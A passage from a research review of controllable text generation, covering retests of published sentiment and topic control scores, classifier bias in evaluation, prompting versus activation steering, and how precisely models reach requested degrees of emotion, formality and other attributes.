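Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the published and new scores was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, so the published scores were a poor guide to how the systems would rank under the same conditions.

DExperts' score probably fell because of a fault in running it. Its published score was 95.4%, but it scored almost exactly 50% on the retest, so the request most likely had no effect on its output. Multi CTG, which was tested only on sentiment and topic together, shows the same pattern. It got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%, which are the rates expected from chance. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code as a black box with its default settings. Excluding DExperts, the retested scores are on average 1.5 points higher than the published ones, so the results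 don't show that authors generally exaggerate.

### Why one classifier misleads

Lorandi and Belz tested the sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews with known ratings. T5 was right 95.2% of the time, DistilBERT 90.5% and DeBERTa 85.7%. DeBERTa was almost always right when it called a review positive, but it missed 27% of the positive reviews. A system whose reviews always had the requested sentiment, half of them positive, would therefore score only about 86% if DeBERTa judged it.

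This may explain why GeDi scores 97.6% with T5 but 81.0% with DeBERTa. GeDi ranks first with two of the classifiers and well behind Prior CTG with the third. DeBERTa comes from the researchers who built Prior CTG, so it isn't a neutral way to compare the two methods. When Lorandi and Belz took a majority vote instead of an average, GeDi moved up to first with 97.4%.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the classifiers share. DistilBERT and T5 learned sentiment from the same collection of film reviews, and all three topic classifiers learned from AGNews. DeBERTa's labels matched the request for 92.3% of Prior CTG's texts, although they were right for only 85.7% of real reviews. The generated texts must be easier to classify than real reviews, perhaps because they use more obvious words. A classifier's score can't show whether such a text is more favourable or only more stereotyped, and Lorandi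 and Belz used no human raters.

A classifier's score is least informative when the method optimises it directly. In Bing and Shao's concept-bottleneck models, codes adjusted to satisfy a built-in classifier produced text that scored at about chance with outside classifiers. The usual training measures had looked normal to the end. The output was either repeated tokens or fluent text about something else, and a language model acting as judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the adjusted code changed the hidden states by 3.3 times their own size in the first layer and 85 times in the last.

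Penalising codes that lay far from the training codes raised accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5% with GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% with Llama. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar codes caused the failure. However, predicting the typical code for the requested labels still worked much better, reaching 67.7% with GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama on the same combinations of attributes.

The older methods also rank differently on their benchmark, which averages accuracy over sentiment, gender, tense and five kinds of cuisine. On a combination of attributes that was absent from training, PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7%, no better than guessing. A CTRL-style model trained on the benchmark's labels scored 68.3%, close to the best published result of 68.7%. CTRL's poor topic score in the other comparison therefore reflects its particular codes more than conditioning on codes in general.

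### Tone in newer models

Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B date from 2023, so their scores show little about current models. AxBench, which used the newer Gemma 2 models, found that prompting clearly outperformed the steering methods it compared. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports a similar comparison averaged over nine models. CAA is contrastive activation addition, described in the previous section. CLAS is a newer method that adapts the steering strength to the text.

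| Attribute | Prompting | CAA | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 23 attributes | 80.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

CLAS has the highest average mainly because of two attributes that models normally refuse to express, toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. Without those two, prompting averages 86.8 and CLAS 84.8. Prompting is nearly perfect for a formal or serious tone but much weaker for an informal one. Formal and serious tones are close to how these models write by default, so a high score for "formal" may reflect that default as much as the model's response to the instruction.

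### Asking for a degree

A model can shift its text toward the requested emotion without shifting it far enough. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) measures this with the gain, the slope of the achieved emotion plotted against the requested one. A gain of 1 means the achieved emotion changes as much as the requested one, and a gain of 0 means the request has no effect. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO method described above, so it doesn't test prompting alone.

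The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When the requested valence was 1, the most pleasant state possible, the answers averaged about 0.19. The correlation between requested and achieved valence was still 0.94 because the answers were in nearly the right order, so tests that report only correlation don't reveal this shortfall.

Kim and Khalid blame the answers sampled for training. The most extreme ones averaged a valence of only about 0.22 in either direction, so DPO training had no strongly emotional answers to use as preferred examples. Requesting extreme emotions more often, and sampling more answers with more randomness, raised the gain for valence to 0.40. Arousal barely improved on average.

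Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring model, which was trained on mostly neutral texts. Such a model tends to give mild scores to texts with strong sentiment. An answer that began "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough" scored only 0.37. A second scoring model gave the same result but may share this tendency, and no people judged the texts.

*SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes a small test of prompting alone, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote positive, negative and neutral story endings. Adding "very" to the request made little difference, the endings tended to be positive, and their sentiment scores rarely reached either extreme. The scores came from VADER, which relies on a list of emotional words and could miss the bleakness of a plainly worded ending.

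Asking for a numerical level doesn't solve the problem either. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, then told them how formal the result was and whether it was too formal or too informal. They tested whether every level could be reached by some request, and whether the level achieved matched the level requested. With five examples and five rounds, Qwen3 4B could reach every level and came fairly close to the one requested, with a median error of 0.09. Without examples, none of the three models compared could reach every level. Even with examples, both Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tended to overshoot after feedback.

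Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples even the one with 14 billion parameters had an average error of about 0.25. Random levels of formality would give an error of 0.33. A model that always wrote at 0.5 would also score 0.25, although the Qwen model's output did vary with the requested level.

Part of the difficulty is putting the request into words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, point out that users have only vague modifiers, such as "not that concise", for small adjustments. Their system turns words like "funny" in a prompt into sliders, which change the next-word probabilities while the model writes. The 12 participants in their study reached a target style more precisely with the sliders than with prompts alone. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people had five attempts to get a model to match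 the style and tone of a target headline without using the headline's own words. They did poorly, even though the model had written the target headline itself. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

### Two requests at once

Lorandi and Belz's results suggest that a second request need not weaken the first. The table uses the majority vote of the three classifiers.

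| System | Sentiment: alone | Sentiment: with topic | Topic: alone | Topic: with sentiment | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.4 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 64.9 | 53.9 |
| PPLM (science only) | 73.2 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 51.9 |
| LLaMa2, zero-shot | 89.1 | 87.6 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 48.4 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 77.0 | 67.9 | 46.8 | 40.7 | 29.3 |

Prior CTG's topic score fell 18 points when it also had to control sentiment, while LLaMa2's scores on both barely fell. LLaMa2's share of texts with both attributes is about what we would expect if its successes on sentiment and topic were independent (0.876 × 0.557 = 0.488). LLaMa2 has trouble controlling topic whether or not it also has to control sentiment.

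Controlling the degree of two attributes at once is harder. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models for five levels of attributes such as humour, persuasiveness and formality. They had GPT-4.1 compare the texts in pairs, then correlated the resulting order with the requested one. For humour in stories, adding a fixed level of persuasiveness lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.36 with Llama 3.2 11B, from 0.95 to 0.81 with Gemma 3 12B, and only from 0.92 to 0.90 with Qwen3 14B. The interference varies greatly between models of similar size. These correlations measure the order of the texts, not how far apart they are, so a score near 1 is compatible with a low gain.

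### Drift and side effects

An instruction can also lose its effect over a long conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be sarcastic or cold, then replayed 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each. The replies drifted back towards each model's default style. This result may not apply to a single long text, because a conversation includes new user messages throughout.

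The most detailed study of side effects concerns rewriting. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Suppose a user wants the difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. They calculate two errors:

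- Miscalibration is the shortfall or excess in the requested direction, divided by the requested change: 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- The side effect is the change at right angles to the request, divided by the total change: 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71.

Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.718, so at least half of its rewrites changed about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. However, most requests involved three attributes, and changing these in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect.

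When asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal too. Its error was 0.535 on requests that went against this association, such as harder but less formal text, and 0.404 on requests that followed it. More detailed prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing the best of many rewrites helped, which shows that the model can produce better rewrites but seldom does.

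Chang and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning to reduce the total error on difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, almost entirely through better calibration, while side effects rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. Before this training, the model had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and an unchanged copy has no side effects. The study scores all four attributes with fixed formulas, such as one based on word and sentence length, so it doesn't show whether requests for a more favourable tone have similar side effects.
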